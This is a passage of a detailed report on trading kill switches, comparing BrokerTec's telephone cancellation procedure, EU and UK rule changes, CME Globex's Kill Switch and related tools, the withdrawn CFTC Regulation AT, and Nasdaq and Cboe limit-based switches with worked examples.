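Every step in the BrokerTec procedure is manual once someone decides to cancel. A customer's request involves at least three people: the caller, a member of Customer Support and a supervisor. A clearing house's request also needs at least three, one at the clearing house and two at BrokerTec. The policy sets no time limit for any step, although its introduction describes RTS 7 as requiring venues to be able to cancel orders "immediately".

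If the call, the email and the checks took four minutes in all, a firm losing money at Knight Capital's average rate of about $163,000 a second would lose about $39 million in that time. Knight traded shares, and losses on a bond and repo venue may not build up as fast, but the example shows why a telephone procedure is no substitute for a firm's own kill switch.

The email is probably the slowest part when there are many orders. At six details per order, a customer with 300 orders on the book would have to supply up to 1,800 details. These may be stored only in the customer's trading system, which may be what has failed. BrokerTec could cancel all of a customer's orders together, so a request to cancel everything should not need such a list, but the policy does not provide a shorter form for that request.

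An order can also trade while staff handle the request. If a support worker confirms that an order is still open and then spends 30 seconds with the supervisor, someone may trade against it in the meantime.

The checks that cause these delays guard against an impostor phoning to have a rival's orders cancelled, or an employee cancelling the wrong customer's orders. They suit a customer with a few stranded orders in a quiet market better than one whose algorithm is still running. To stop a running algorithm, BrokerTec would have needed to suspend the customer's access as well as cancel its orders, but its procedure for customer requests does not mention suspension.

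A venue can reduce the delay by letting firms operate its kill switch themselves, as CME does on Globex. RTS 7 leaves this choice to the venue, so the BrokerTec procedure is one way to comply and may not be typical of large share or futures exchanges.

### The proposed recast of RTS 7

ESMA's draft RTS 7a would replace RTS 7 entirely, for reasons that have little to do with kill switches. After the energy crisis of 2022, the EU amended MiFID II to require venues to halt or constrain trading in emergencies as well as after sharp price moves, and asked ESMA for technical standards on circuit breakers. Parts of RTS 7 also overlapped or conflicted with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has governed the security and reliability of financial firms' IT since January 2025.

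ESMA moved the kill provision and the suspension power from Article 18 to Article 16 without changing their wording. A venue would have to operate its kill switch in the same circumstances as now, and the same parties could request a suspension. The uncertainty over a clearing member's request would remain.

The renumbering has introduced a mistake. In the draft, Article 18 covers how venues calibrate their circuit breakers, and its paragraph 2(c) covers overriding the settings by hand, but the rule on compliance staff still cites "Article 18(2)(c)" for the kill functionality. Venues are unlikely to misunderstand the rule, because the same sentence uses the term "kill functionality", but the reference needs correcting before the text becomes law.

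The draft would also widen the gap between what regulators learn about circuit breakers and what they learn about kill switches. Venues would use a standard template to report to their national regulator every year on how their circuit breakers work. The template has an optional field for the main events that triggered the circuit breakers in the previous year, but no field for the kill functionality.

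ESMA sent the draft of RTS 7a to the European Commission on 10 April 2025, and the Commission had three months to decide whether to endorse it. It is unclear what has happened to the draft since then. According to the European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025), the Commission will not adopt a group of "non-essential" technical measures before 1 October 2027. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non essential Level 2 acts* (2025) lists some of the postponed measures, including the standard on notifications by systematic internalisers (firms that regularly trade with clients outside a venue), which ESMA had submitted in the same report as RTS 7a. RTS 7a is not on that list, but the list is incomplete, so it may also have been postponed.

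ESMA has confirmed that venues must continue to follow RTS 7 until RTS 7a applies. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* lists the article as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes. Member states had until 29 September 2025 to adopt the revised directive's changes into national law, as CMS's *Second ESMA Public Statement on the Application of the MiFID II / MiFIR Review* notes. In August 2026, Regulation Tomorrow's *Dutch Implementation Act on the MiFID II review* (2026) reported that the Netherlands had yet to announce when its implementing act, including the new rules on emergencies, would enter into force.

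The delay makes little practical difference to the kill functionality. If the Commission adopts the draft unchanged, references to the old regulation will count as references to the new one, and a venue will mostly need to update the article numbers in its policy.

### Proposed changes in the UK

The UK is revising its own version separately. In July 2026 the FCA published a consultation on equity markets, *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026). A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026), reports that the FCA would move provisions of UK RTS 7 into the Market Conduct section of its Handbook. It doesn't identify the provisions, so they may or may not include Article 18. The FCA's own summary of its proposals contains no change to a venue's power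 to cancel orders.

A transfer would mainly move the rule to a different place and would not in itself change what venues have to do.

The consultation's proposed guidance on outages may matter more in practice. If a venue's matching engine fails, the venue may be unable to use its kill switch, and its members may be unable to cancel orders or find out which have traded. The FCA wants venues to respond to outages more clearly and predictably. It is taking comments until 16 October 2026 and aims to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027.

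## The CME Globex kill switch

Trading firms and their clearing members operate the CME Globex kill switch themselves through a web page, whereas BrokerTec's customers had to phone BrokerTec's staff. The change log in CME Group's *Risk Management Tools User Manual* (2025) first lists Kill Switch in October 2013, about 14 months after Knight Capital's loss.

### Sessions, firms and clearing members

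CME calls each use of the switch a "kill". According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, a kill can apply to a SenderComp, an execution firm or a legal clearing entity. A SenderComp is a seven-character code that identifies a session (the connection carrying the orders) and the firm using it. An execution firm is a trading firm, which may have many sessions. A legal clearing entity is the clearing member behind one or more of these firms. A kill at any level also covers everything below it.

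Kill Switch has no level for a single algorithm, so a firm that runs five algorithms through one session cannot use it to stop only the faulty one. The firm would have to give each algorithm its own session in advance or use a switch in its own systems. An administrator also cannot kill several sessions with one instruction unless it kills the whole firm. To stop three sessions out of four, the administrator has to send three instructions while the faulty programs keep running.

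The scope of a kill also depends on who clears the firm's trades. Globex hosts several exchanges, including CME itself and the Chicago Board of Trade (CBOT), and a firm may use a different clearing member for each. If it does, a kill by its CME clearing member stops its orders on CME but not on CBOT. A kill by the firm itself can cover every exchange it can access.

### Who may kill, see and lift

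A clearing member's risk administrators get access to Kill Switch automatically. A trading firm's administrators get access only if the firm's clearing member applies for them. CME checks the paperwork before granting access, so the firm has to arrange it before an emergency.

| Administrator | May kill | May see | May lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own sessions, or the whole firm | Kills by its clearing member and by CME | Kills by any administrator of the same firm |
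| Clearing member | Sessions and firms it guarantees, or its entire clearing entity | Kills by trading firms and by CME | Kills made in the clearing member's role |
| CME | Any session, firm or clearing entity | Kills by trading firms and clearing members | Kills made in CME's role, and others by acting in the role concerned |

A trading firm cannot overrule its clearing member. If the clearing member blocks the firm because it doubts the firm can pay, the firm can see the kill but has to persuade the clearing member to lift it. The same restriction protects the firm, because its clearing member cannot mistakenly restart a faulty session that the firm has stopped.

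CME staff cannot change another party's kill in their own role, but they can act as an administrator of a trading firm or clearing member, with the same rights as that administrator. They could therefore lift a clearing member's kill by acting as its administrator. The manual does not specify when they may do this or whose consent they need.

When the switch rejects an order, the trading firm receives a message naming the kind of administrator who imposed the kill and the entity the kill covers. The firm then knows whether to look for the cause internally or call its clearing member.

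### An example with seven sessions

Suppose a clearing member guarantees two trading firms. Firm A has three sessions, A1 to A3, and Firm B has four, B1 to B4. A program on A1 starts sending wrong orders, and Firm A's administrator kills that session. The administrator then suspects the fault has spread and kills the whole firm. The clearing member, unsure what is happening, kills its entire clearing entity.

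| Step | Instruction | Kills in force | Blocked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm A kills A1 | A1 | A1 |
| 2 | Firm A kills Firm A | A1, Firm A | A1–A3 |
| 3 | Clearing member kills its clearing entity | A1, Firm A, clearing entity | All seven |
| 4 | Firm A lifts the kill on Firm A | A1, clearing entity | All seven |
| 5 | Clearing member lifts the kill on its clearing entity | A1 | A1 |
| 6 | Firm A lifts the kill on A1 | None | None |

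Step 4 changes nothing for the traders, because the clearing member's kill still covers all of them. After step 5, both of the wider kills have been lifted and six sessions can trade, but A1 cannot, because a kill remains in force until someone lifts it at the level where it was made. A general restart therefore does not restart the program that caused the trouble.

It also means a restart can need several people. If the clearing member, rather than Firm A itself, had imposed the kill on Firm A at step 2, Firm A could not have carried out step 4. All three of its sessions would have stayed blocked after step 5 until the clearing member lifted that kill too.

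Firm B did nothing wrong, but it lost its working orders at step 3 and could not trade until step 5. Lifting the block does not restore the cancelled orders, so Firm B has to resend them and may have lost its place in the queue. A clearing member can cancel orders and block trading for all its customers with one button and a confirmation, which is a reason to prefer the narrowest kill that contains the problem.

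### Limits of the switch

CME Group's *Kill Switch* states that blocking takes less than one second but cancellations may take longer. Working orders can still trade until the switch cancels them, and CME gives no maximum time for cancellation. A firm with 4,000 working orders in a fast market should expect some to trade after it activates the switch. CME Group's *Risk Management Services* says CME offers its risk tools on a "best-efforts basis", so the one-second figure is not a guarantee.

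The switch does not cancel mass quotes, which are messages that let a market maker post prices in many instruments at once. It blocks new mass quotes but leaves existing ones on the book. If prices then jump, other traders can trade against quotes the market maker can no longer update. This may be the switch's most serious limit for an options market maker, because those quotes could make up most of its exposure.

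A kill sent while a market is closed, or in the last 30 seconds before it opens, also leaves working orders on the book. Suppose a firm discovers overnight that 200 orders have the wrong price. Killing its sessions blocks new orders, but those 200 remain and can trade as soon as the market opens. The manual does not specify whether the switch removes them automatically at the open, so the firm needs someone to check the book and another way to cancel the orders.

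Kill Switch affects only orders for CME's "core match engines". CME does not define the phrase on these pages, but it lists Kill Switch under futures and options. The EBS currency markets and BrokerTec's bond markets have separate risk tools, so a firm that hedges bond futures with bonds on BrokerTec cannot assume that one kill will stop its orders in both markets.

A kill also blocks some messages that a firm might need to deal with any orders that survive it. CME Group's *Message Impact* lists cancellations of individual orders and order status requests among the blocked messages. To cancel or check a surviving order, the firm would have to use the FirmSoft tool or phone the exchange's control centre.

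Two broader messages still get through, one that cancels all of a firm's quotes, and one that cancels all its orders on a particular matching engine. CME cannot block them because each may cover several exchanges, including some where the kill does not apply. A blocked firm can use them to remove leftover orders and quotes, but it cannot choose which ones. A market maker blocked on one exchange may therefore have to withdraw good quotes on another to remove its stale ones.

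CME's summary of the tool describes a stricter block than this list does, in which customers can send only the messages that keep their connection alive. The list is probably the better guide because it is more specific and explains its exceptions, but a firm that relies on either message should test it first.

The switch makes no exception for orders that would reduce risk. If Firm A has bought 500 futures contracts by mistake, it can still sell them through A2 or A3 after killing A1, but not after killing the whole firm.

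### Other ways to stop orders on Globex

Several other CME tools do part of what Kill Switch does. One of them, cancel on disconnect, automatically cancels a firm's orders when its connection fails. According to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, each customer chooses an interval within which its system must send at least one message. If none arrives, CME sends a test message and waits for another interval. If there is still no reply, it closes the connection and cancels the orders. With a 30-second interval, orders could therefore remain on the book for about a minute after the firm lost control of them.

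This tool leaves good-till-cancelled and good-till-date orders in place, whereas Kill Switch cancels both. It does not act when a firm logs out normally or when a backup connection takes over. If the connection drops during the no-cancel part of the pre-opening period, the tool runs but cancels nothing. CME switches it on for every new SenderComp, and only a clearing member's administrator can ask to turn it off.

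The Risk Management Interface lets a clearing member block a single account. CME Group's *Block and Unblock Order Entry* explains that the clearing member chooses whether to block futures or options, and buying or selling, and may limit the block to certain products. In the example of the 500 contracts, it could block further buying but leave the account free to sell. The block does not remove existing buy orders, which the clearing member can cancel only through CME's programming interface, not the web page. Only the clearing member can lift the block, although in an emergency it can ask CME to remove all the blocks on an account.

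Every clearing member must set credit limits, which CME Globex Credit Controls enforces automatically. When a firm's exposure reaches its limit, the system rejects new orders that would increase it but still accepts cancellations. Clearing members could previously choose to have the system cancel all working orders at that point. CME removed this option in August 2023, so working orders must now be cancelled separately.

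The credit limits also apply to each day separately, because the system resets completed positions to zero at 4.30 p.m. Chicago time. A firm with a $10 million limit could buy contracts that count for $9 million every day from Monday to Friday, and end the week with a position that counts for $45 million without ever breaching the limit. The clearing member has to monitor that total by other means.

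CME can close a firm's connection port, but this protects the exchange's systems more than it protects the firm, whose working orders can stay on the book. It charges $1,000 for each session it closes, up to $10,000 per event. It can also block the firm's range of internet addresses.

A firm that phones the control centre to cancel its remaining orders must give a registered login and answer security questions. Staff ask the caller to rank the orders by risk. Staff also confirm which ones to cancel and search the book again afterwards.

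| Tool | Who or what triggers it | New orders | Existing orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch | Trading firm, clearing member or CME | Blocked | Cancelled, with the exceptions above |
| Cancel on disconnect | Lost connection | Possible after reconnecting | Cancelled, except longer-dated orders |
| Risk Management Interface | Clearing member | Blocked by account, side and product | Stay unless the clearing member cancels them |
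| Credit Controls | Breach of a limit | Blocked if they add to the exposure | Stay |
| Port closure | CME | Cannot arrive by that connection | Stay unless cancel on disconnect is on |

Kill Switch is the only one of these tools that combines an immediate block with cancellation across a whole firm. But a person has to activate it, whereas cancel on disconnect and the credit limits work automatically. A firm has to depend on those automatic tools when its staff have not noticed a fault.

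### What Regulation AT would have required

CME built its switch before any US regulator proposed requiring one on futures exchanges. In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed Regulation AT. By then, automated systems were involved in over 60 per cent of futures trading volume, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015). The CFTC wanted controls on orders at the trading firm, the clearing member and the exchange.

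Trading firms covered by the CFTC's proposal would have needed pre-trade controls and systems to cancel orders and monitor their connections. JWG's *Key takeaways from the CFTC's proposed rules on automated trading* lists "kill switches" among these controls. Firms would also have needed qualified staff to watch the algorithms continuously, and would have had to test their code, keep copies of it and report on their compliance every year. These duties resemble those in RTS 6 and, like them, would have applied to slow algorithms as well as fast ones.

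Clearing members would have had to apply their own controls to orders from these firms. For orders that went straight to the exchange, the exchange would have had to provide controls for the clearing member to use.

The CFTC's proposal would also have required exchanges to have their own kill switches. The CFTC proposed to let each exchange decide whether a firm could still send risk-reducing orders after a kill, but asked whether it should be more prescriptive. For example, an exchange could have let a firm sell the 500 unwanted contracts while blocking all its other orders. CME's Kill Switch has no such exception, although a clearing member can do something similar by blocking one side of an account.

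Bernstein, Martin and Serafini (2015) noted in *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* that the CFTC regarded many of the measures as best practices the industry had already adopted. The dispute was mainly about turning them into law and about who would have to register.

### Objections and withdrawal

The proposal would have required some firms trading only their own money to register with the CFTC for the first time. Several businesses that use futures to hedge objected. In comment letters summarised by DSG (2016), some commenters argued that a business that had bought direct access only to keep up with the market would face the same rules as an algorithmic trader. Others feared that the CFTC could demand a firm's source code, a valuable secret, without a subpoena. Many also thought that checking the same order at three points was costly and redundant.

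The CFTC softened its proposal in November 2016. *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) would still have required controls at the exchange, but the other set could sit with either the trading firm or its broker. The law firm Skadden (2016) noted that a trading firm could hand over its controls only if this was technologically feasible and the broker agreed. A new threshold based on trading volume would have limited the rules to about 120 firms, whereas some commenters had expected the original version to cover thousands. The CFTC could have obtained source code only by subpoena or through a special request approved by the commissioners.

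Commenters still found the revised proposal too prescriptive and its benefits too small for the cost, and the CFTC withdrew both versions in July 2020 by three votes to two. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) specifically rejected the registration requirement, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of required controls. Its summary of the objections does not single out kill switches, so the kill switch requirement seems to have been dropped along with the rest of the proposal, not because anyone showed that it was a bad idea.

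CFTC Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while markets and computers kept changing. He thought exchanges understood the risks of their own systems better than the regulator did and needed freedom to adapt. His objection is reasonable for detailed technical settings but weaker for a requirement that firms be able to cancel their orders, which the EU has imposed since 2018 without prescribing the technology.

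Brian Quintenz, another commissioner in the majority, thought exchanges and firms already had good reason to adopt sound controls. CME's introduction of Kill Switch in 2013 supports his view about exchanges, but it doesn't show that every trading firm would build or request a switch without being told to.

### The principles adopted in its place

The CFTC replaced Regulation AT with three principles for futures exchanges, effective 11 January 2021. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions linked to electronic trading. It must apply its own pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders, whether a person or an algorithm produced them. It must also promptly notify CFTC staff of any significant disruption. FindKnowDo's *Effective and Compliance Dates Set for CFTC Rule Amendments* gives 12 July 2021 as the compliance deadline.

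An exchange can satisfy the first two principles with rules and controls that are "reasonably designed" for the purpose. Dan Berkovitz, one of the two commissioners who had voted against withdrawing Regulation AT, supported this final version. One reason he gave, in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, was that the CFTC kept its authority to interpret and enforce the standards.

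The principles do not mention a kill switch. CME can cite its switch as one of its controls, but another exchange could try to show that different controls were reasonable. The second principle covers only pre-trade controls, so it does not by itself require an exchange to be able to cancel orders already on the book. That power fits better under the general duty to mitigate disruptions.

No US futures rule appears to require trading firms to have a kill switch. The 2021 principles apply to exchanges, and the proposal that would have covered trading firms was withdrawn. An exchange's rulebook, a contract with a clearing member or a general duty to supervise trading could still require one in a particular case. CME expects firms to monitor their electronic activity at all times, but its published pages present Kill Switch as an optional tool that firms may request. Even if a firm never requests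 it, its clearing member or CME can still stop its orders on Globex.

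## Kill switches at Nasdaq and Cboe

The CFTC dropped its plan to make futures trading firms install their own controls, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock and options markets, has required brokers to have such controls since 2011. The SEC's rule is mostly meant to stop bad orders before they reach an exchange. Exchanges later introduced kill switches for orders already on the book, and using them is voluntary.

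### What the market access rule demands

SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, applies to broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar venue. It covers their own orders and those of customers who trade under their market participant identifier (MPID), the code that identifies a firm to the exchange.

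Some brokers had been letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

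The rule requires a broker to have financial controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear erroneous. The broker's regulatory controls must block orders that fail any regulatory requirement that applies before order entry, as well as orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade. They must also keep unauthorised people off the trading systems and give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

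These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker therefore cannot rely on a customer's assurance that the customer runs its own checks, as the SEC understood some brokers were doing. The main exception is that a broker may hand specific controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, if that customer's position in the transaction and relationship with the ultimate customer let it apply them more effectively. According to the National Law Review, the SEC's staff said in 2014 that this exception covers only regulatory controls, and only if the customer is not trading for its own account. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) presents such answers as the staff's views, which do not bind the Commission.

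A broker may use software from a vendor or an exchange, as long as it understands how the software works and chooses the settings itself. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that supervises US brokers, describes a typical failure in which a broker lets an exchange or other venue set the financial thresholds for its orders unilaterally. An exchange's kill switch runs on the exchange's machines, but the broker still has to choose the limit that the exchange enforces.

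The SEC's summary of the rule doesn't list a power to cancel orders already on the book. The specific financial controls all concern the entry of orders, and the SEC insisted that they operate before the trade. A broker must also limit its financial exposure and manage the risks of market access in general. It would be hard to argue that a firm unable to withdraw its orders was doing that well, but this is an inference from a broad duty. Article 12 of RTS 6 explicitly requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

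### The industry's proposal and the 2012 roundtable

Brokers had to comply with the market access rule from 14 July 2011, just over a year before Knight Capital's software failed. The SEC called a public roundtable on market technology for 2 October 2012, and four days before it, a group of exchanges, brokers and investment firms submitted a plan.

The letter from the Industry Working Group (2012) explains why existing safeguards did not stop the losses in August. Order and trade volumes were abnormally high, but prices had not moved far enough to trigger the circuit breakers on individual shares. The rules for undoing clearly erroneous trades also depended on price, so most of the trades stood. The group wanted a control that measured how much a firm had traded, regardless of price movements.

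Its main proposal was a limit at each exchange on a firm's "peak net notional exposure". The exchange would take the firm's net position in each share, long or short, value it in dollars and add up the amounts without regard to sign. The group's example has four trades:

- The firm buys 100 shares of XYZ at $10 and sells 40 of them, leaving it $600 long.
- It sells short 100 shares of ABC at $5 and buys back 20, leaving it $400 short.

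The firm's exposure is $1,000. The exchange would send automatic alerts as this exposure approached the limit, and the firm could raise the limit if it found a good reason for the extra trading. If the firm breached the limit, the exchange would shut down the firm's trading session. Trading could resume only after an authorised person at the firm confirmed by voice that it was safe and the exchange accepted the confirmation.

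The group wanted these limits to be mandatory for every broker-dealer on an exchange. It also suggested giving clearing firms access to them and studying whether DTCC, which owns the clearing house for US shares, could run a single control across all markets. The group cited preliminary data as a sign that the limits "would have helped" in recent incidents, but its letter does not include the figures. The signatories included executives of NYSE Euronext, Nasdaq OMX and BATS, the exchanges that would have had to build the system.

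According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, the panellists who discussed responses to malfunctions all supported kill switches but could not agree on how to implement them. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, wondered whether switches with limits that adjusted to conditions would add more complexity, and whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better. The panellists also liked simplicity, but they wanted several layers and thresholds, and time for a firm to explain itself before the switch was triggered, which would make the tool slower and less simple.

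Participants in the SEC roundtable differed most on whether a person or a program should trigger the kill switch. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market "Kill Switch" Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012) reports that Jamil Nazrali of the investment firm Citadel wanted each firm to have a manual switch, with a separate connection or web page for quickly canceling its open orders. Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, thought automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones because, like any software, they can malfunction. Elizabeth King of the trading firm GETCO supported a switch as an extra layer of protection if the procedures for notifying and disconnecting a firm were clear. MacSweeney's *It's Time to Get Serious About Software Testing, Says SEC Roundtable* reports that Anna Ewing, Nasdaq OMX's chief information officer, warned against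 treating the switch as "the big red easy button".

Steinberg's point is fair, but it applies mainly to false alarms. If an automatic switch fails to trigger, the firm is no worse off than it would be without one, unless the firm has relaxed its other controls because it trusts the switch.

By December 2012, exchanges in the US and Europe were putting kill switches in place, according to Flanagan (2012), *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*. In a joint statement of November 2013, MIAX's *Self-Regulatory Organizations Response to SEC for Strengthening Critical Market Infrastructure* (2013), the stock exchanges said that after a year they were still working towards a consensus on a common design. The options exchanges already had kill switches, and each agreed to improve its own.

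### Nasdaq's switch for shares

Nasdaq (2014) filed its rule for an equity kill switch, Rule 6130, on 4 February 2014 and planned to offer the free, optional tool from 1 March. Nasdaq said it had coordinated with other exchanges and FINRA to offer a standard level of protection. But its rule left out the mandatory limits in the working group's letter, so a firm that doesn't sign up has no limit under Rule 6130.

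A firm that signs up sets a dollar limit, which the 2014 rule called its "net notional risk exposure", for each of its MPIDs. Nasdaq emails the firm when the running total of its trades for the day passes 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of the limit. Once the total exceeds the limit, Nasdaq disables the MPID's order entry ports and cancels its open orders. A final notice to the firm and Nasdaq's operations staff gives the number of orders the switch has cancelled and the number that remain.

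The remaining orders are those waiting for an auction. Nasdaq opens and closes the trading day with auctions, and shortly before each one it stops firms from cancelling their auction orders. The same ban applies to the kill switch. In 2014 it ran from 9.28 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3.50 to 4 p.m. If the switch is triggered at 3.55 p.m. while a firm has 200 orders in the closing auction, all 200 can still trade at the close. Nasdaq cancels whatever is left unfilled afterwards.

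To resume trading, the firm must contact Nasdaq's operations staff. Under the Nasdaq filing, it must explain why the switch was triggered and why it can safely trade again. The rule mentions only a request for reactivation, and the filing sets no standard for judging the explanation. RTS 6 does not require a firm to explain itself to anyone outside the firm before trading resumes, and neither does Globex when the firm triggered the kill switch itself.

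### Working out the limit

Although the 2014 rule called the total "net", its text contained no formula. The formula appeared only in 2020, when Nasdaq amended the rule. In the notice of that change published by the SEC (2020), Nasdaq acknowledges that it had never explicitly defined the figure and explains that both purchases and sales count as positive amounts. Only executed orders count. The total is therefore the sum, over all the day's trades in all shares, of the number of shares times the price:

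total = (shares₁ × price₁) + (shares₂ × price₂) + …

This figure is gross, so selling shares the firm has just bought increases it. Suppose a firm sets a limit of $1 million and makes five trades in shares A and B.

| Trade | Value | Nasdaq's total | Share of limit | Result | Net exposure under the working group's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 10,000 A at $30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 30% | None | $300,000 |
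| Sells 10,000 A at $30 | $300,000 | $600,000 | 60% | 50% warning | $0 |
| Buys 8,000 B at $25 | $200,000 | $800,000 | 80% | 75% warning | $200,000 |
| Sells 4,400 B at $25 | $110,000 | $910,000 | 91% | 85% and 90% warnings | $90,000 |
| Buys 4,000 B at $25 | $100,000 | $1,010,000 | 101% | Switch trips | $190,000 |

The switch trips while the firm holds only 7,600 shares of B, worth $190,000. Under the formula in the working group's letter, the firm would never have used more than 30 per cent of the same limit. The fifth trade stands even though it took the firm over the limit, because the switch acts only after a trade.

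The gross formula is awkward for a market maker, which buys and sells all day and may finish with no position. If it normally trades $500 million a day on Nasdaq, it needs a limit a little above that, or the switch will stop it on an ordinary day. A faulty program that starts at the opening could buy about $500 million of shares before the switch trips. The same fault late in the day, after $450 million of normal trading, would trip the switch after about $50 million. The rule allows a firm to start with a low limit and raise it during the day, which reduces this problem but requires someone to keep adjusting the limit.

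The emails may also come too late to help. If all the orders in the SEC's example traded immediately, the runaway algorithm would trade $6 million of shares every second. With a limit of $60 million, the first warning would go out after five seconds, the 95 per cent warning after nine and a half, and the switch would trip after ten. The warnings are more useful for slow faults, since only the automatic cutoff matters against one this fast.

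A Q&A that Nasdaq published in 2020 describes further limits of its kill switch. The switch is a "post trade, best efforts process", so Nasdaq does not promise how fast it will work. If Nasdaq later cancels or corrects a trade, the original amount still counts towards the total. Orders that Nasdaq has passed on to other exchanges do not count, and the switch does not cancel them.

Nasdaq also runs two smaller stock exchanges, BX and PSX, and each of the three keeps a separate total. A firm with a $1 million limit on each could trade almost $3 million of shares across the group without reaching any of the limits. The working group's idea of one control across all markets was meant to close this kind of gap.

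Within one exchange, the switch covers everything under an MPID. If three trading desks share an MPID, they share one limit, and a fault at one desk stops all three.

The questions and answers also show that a firm can trigger the automatic switch at once by lowering its limit below the current total. This is close to the manual switch that Citadel had asked for, but it works only if the total is already above zero. In 2014, a firm that had 300 wrong orders on the book but had not yet traded that day could not use this method, because its total was still zero.

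### What changed in 2020 and 2025

The 2020 amendment partly solved that problem. It renamed the old figure "gross executed risk exposure", which is what it had always measured, and added a second, "gross notional risk exposure", which also counts unexecuted orders on Nasdaq's book. Suppose a firm has traded $400,000 of shares and has another $650,000 of orders waiting. If its limit is $1 million, the first measure is 40 per cent of the limit, but the second is $1.05 million, which triggers the kill switch. Bad orders may therefore be cancelled before they trade. The second measure excludes auction orders that have no price limit, presumably because Nasdaq cannot know in advance the price at which they will trade.

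If open orders count toward a limit, a market maker would need a much higher limit than its likely trades justify, because it may keep quotes in thousands of stocks at once and expect only a few to trade.

The amendment also added a pre-trade cap on the value of a single order. Nasdaq rejects an order above the cap but does not affect the firm's other orders.

Clearing members gained the most, because a firm that does not clear its own trades may now authorise its clearing member to set and adjust its kill switch limits. In the SEC notice, Nasdaq argues that clearing members should be able to set the limits as well as see them, since they bear the risk. An authorised clearing member receives the warnings, and either it or the firm may ask Nasdaq to reactivate the MPID. The clearing member can also in effect stop the firm by lowering the limit far enough to trip the switch.

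The firm can withdraw this authority at any time, which weakens the arrangement in the case a clearing member most fears, when the firm is in trouble and wants to keep trading. On Globex, a clearing member can use the kill switch without the firm's consent. A clearing member that wants the same certainty at Nasdaq would have to get it by contract, for example by making its guarantee conditional on the authorisation.

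In 2025 Nasdaq changed another rule, Equity 6, Section 4, under which it shares a firm's risk settings with its clearing member. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* describes the purpose as permitting "the Allocation of Responsibility to Clearing Members". Firms have been able to delegate the kill switch to clearing members since 2020, and the change appears to let them delegate their other risk settings too, such as limits on individual orders. If so, a clearing member with permission can now control what a firm may send as well as when Nasdaq stops it.

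In the 2020 notice, Nasdaq states that its controls supplement a firm's own systems and may not meet all of the firm's needs, and that using the kill switch "will not automatically constitute compliance" with exchange or federal rules, including the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The disclaimer has a basis in Rule 15c3-5, which requires controls that act before the trade, while the kill switch acts after it. A broker that let its clearing member choose the limit would also struggle to claim direct and exclusive control of it. The broker can accept the clearing member's limit as an extra safeguard, but it still needs its own controls.

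### Nasdaq's options markets

Nasdaq's kill switch for options, which the SEC approved in 2015, lets a member cancel its open orders and block new ones by sending a message to the exchange's system. The switch is not tied to a dollar limit. To trade again, the member must ask Nasdaq's staff to re-enable order entry.

The two designs catch different faults. Suppose a pricing error leads a firm to offer 50 option contracts for $1 each when they are worth $4. One contract usually covers 100 shares, so the firm stands to lose $15,000, but the orders total only $5,000 and would use up little of a dollar limit. A trader who sees the mistake can send the message and remove them. But someone has to be watching to send the message, whereas the limit on the equity market works unattended.

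Options exchanges partly cover that second case with other automatic tools. In the joint statement reported by MIAX, they agreed to develop or improve price filters, "drill-through" protections (which stop an order from trading through one price level after another), and "activity-based kick outs". The kick outs sound closest to Nasdaq's equity switch, since they depend on how active a firm has been.

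The rule for the options switch is now Options 3, Section 17 of the Nasdaq Options Market's rulebook. In 2026 Nasdaq filed to amend it and many other rules in connection with a move to new technology. The filing has separate sections for the kill switch, the automatic risk protections and the detection of a lost connection.

### Cboe's exchanges and NYSE

Cboe, the exchange group that began as the Chicago Board Options Exchange, uses both approaches. On BZX, one of its stock exchanges, firms can set dollar limits much like Nasdaq's. According to the SEC notice, BZX's gross limit on executed trades is similar to Nasdaq's original measure. BZX also has a net limit, which counts purchases as positive and sales as negative and leaves out unexecuted orders. As at Nasdaq, a firm may let its clearing member set the limits.

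The choice of formula makes a large difference. The four trades in the working group's letter, in XYZ and ABC, produce three different totals:

| Formula | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gross executed (Nasdaq; BZX is similar) | $1,000 + $400 + $500 + $100 | $2,000 |
| Net within each share, then added (working group) | $600 + $400 | $1,000 |
| Purchases minus sales (BZX's net limit) | $1,000 − $400 − $500 + $100 | $200 |

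The net limit on BZX is the least strict. A firm that wrongly bought $50 million of one stock and sold short $50 million of another would have a net total of zero, yet could lose money on both. The gross limit would catch this, so a firm on BZX has reason to set both limits.

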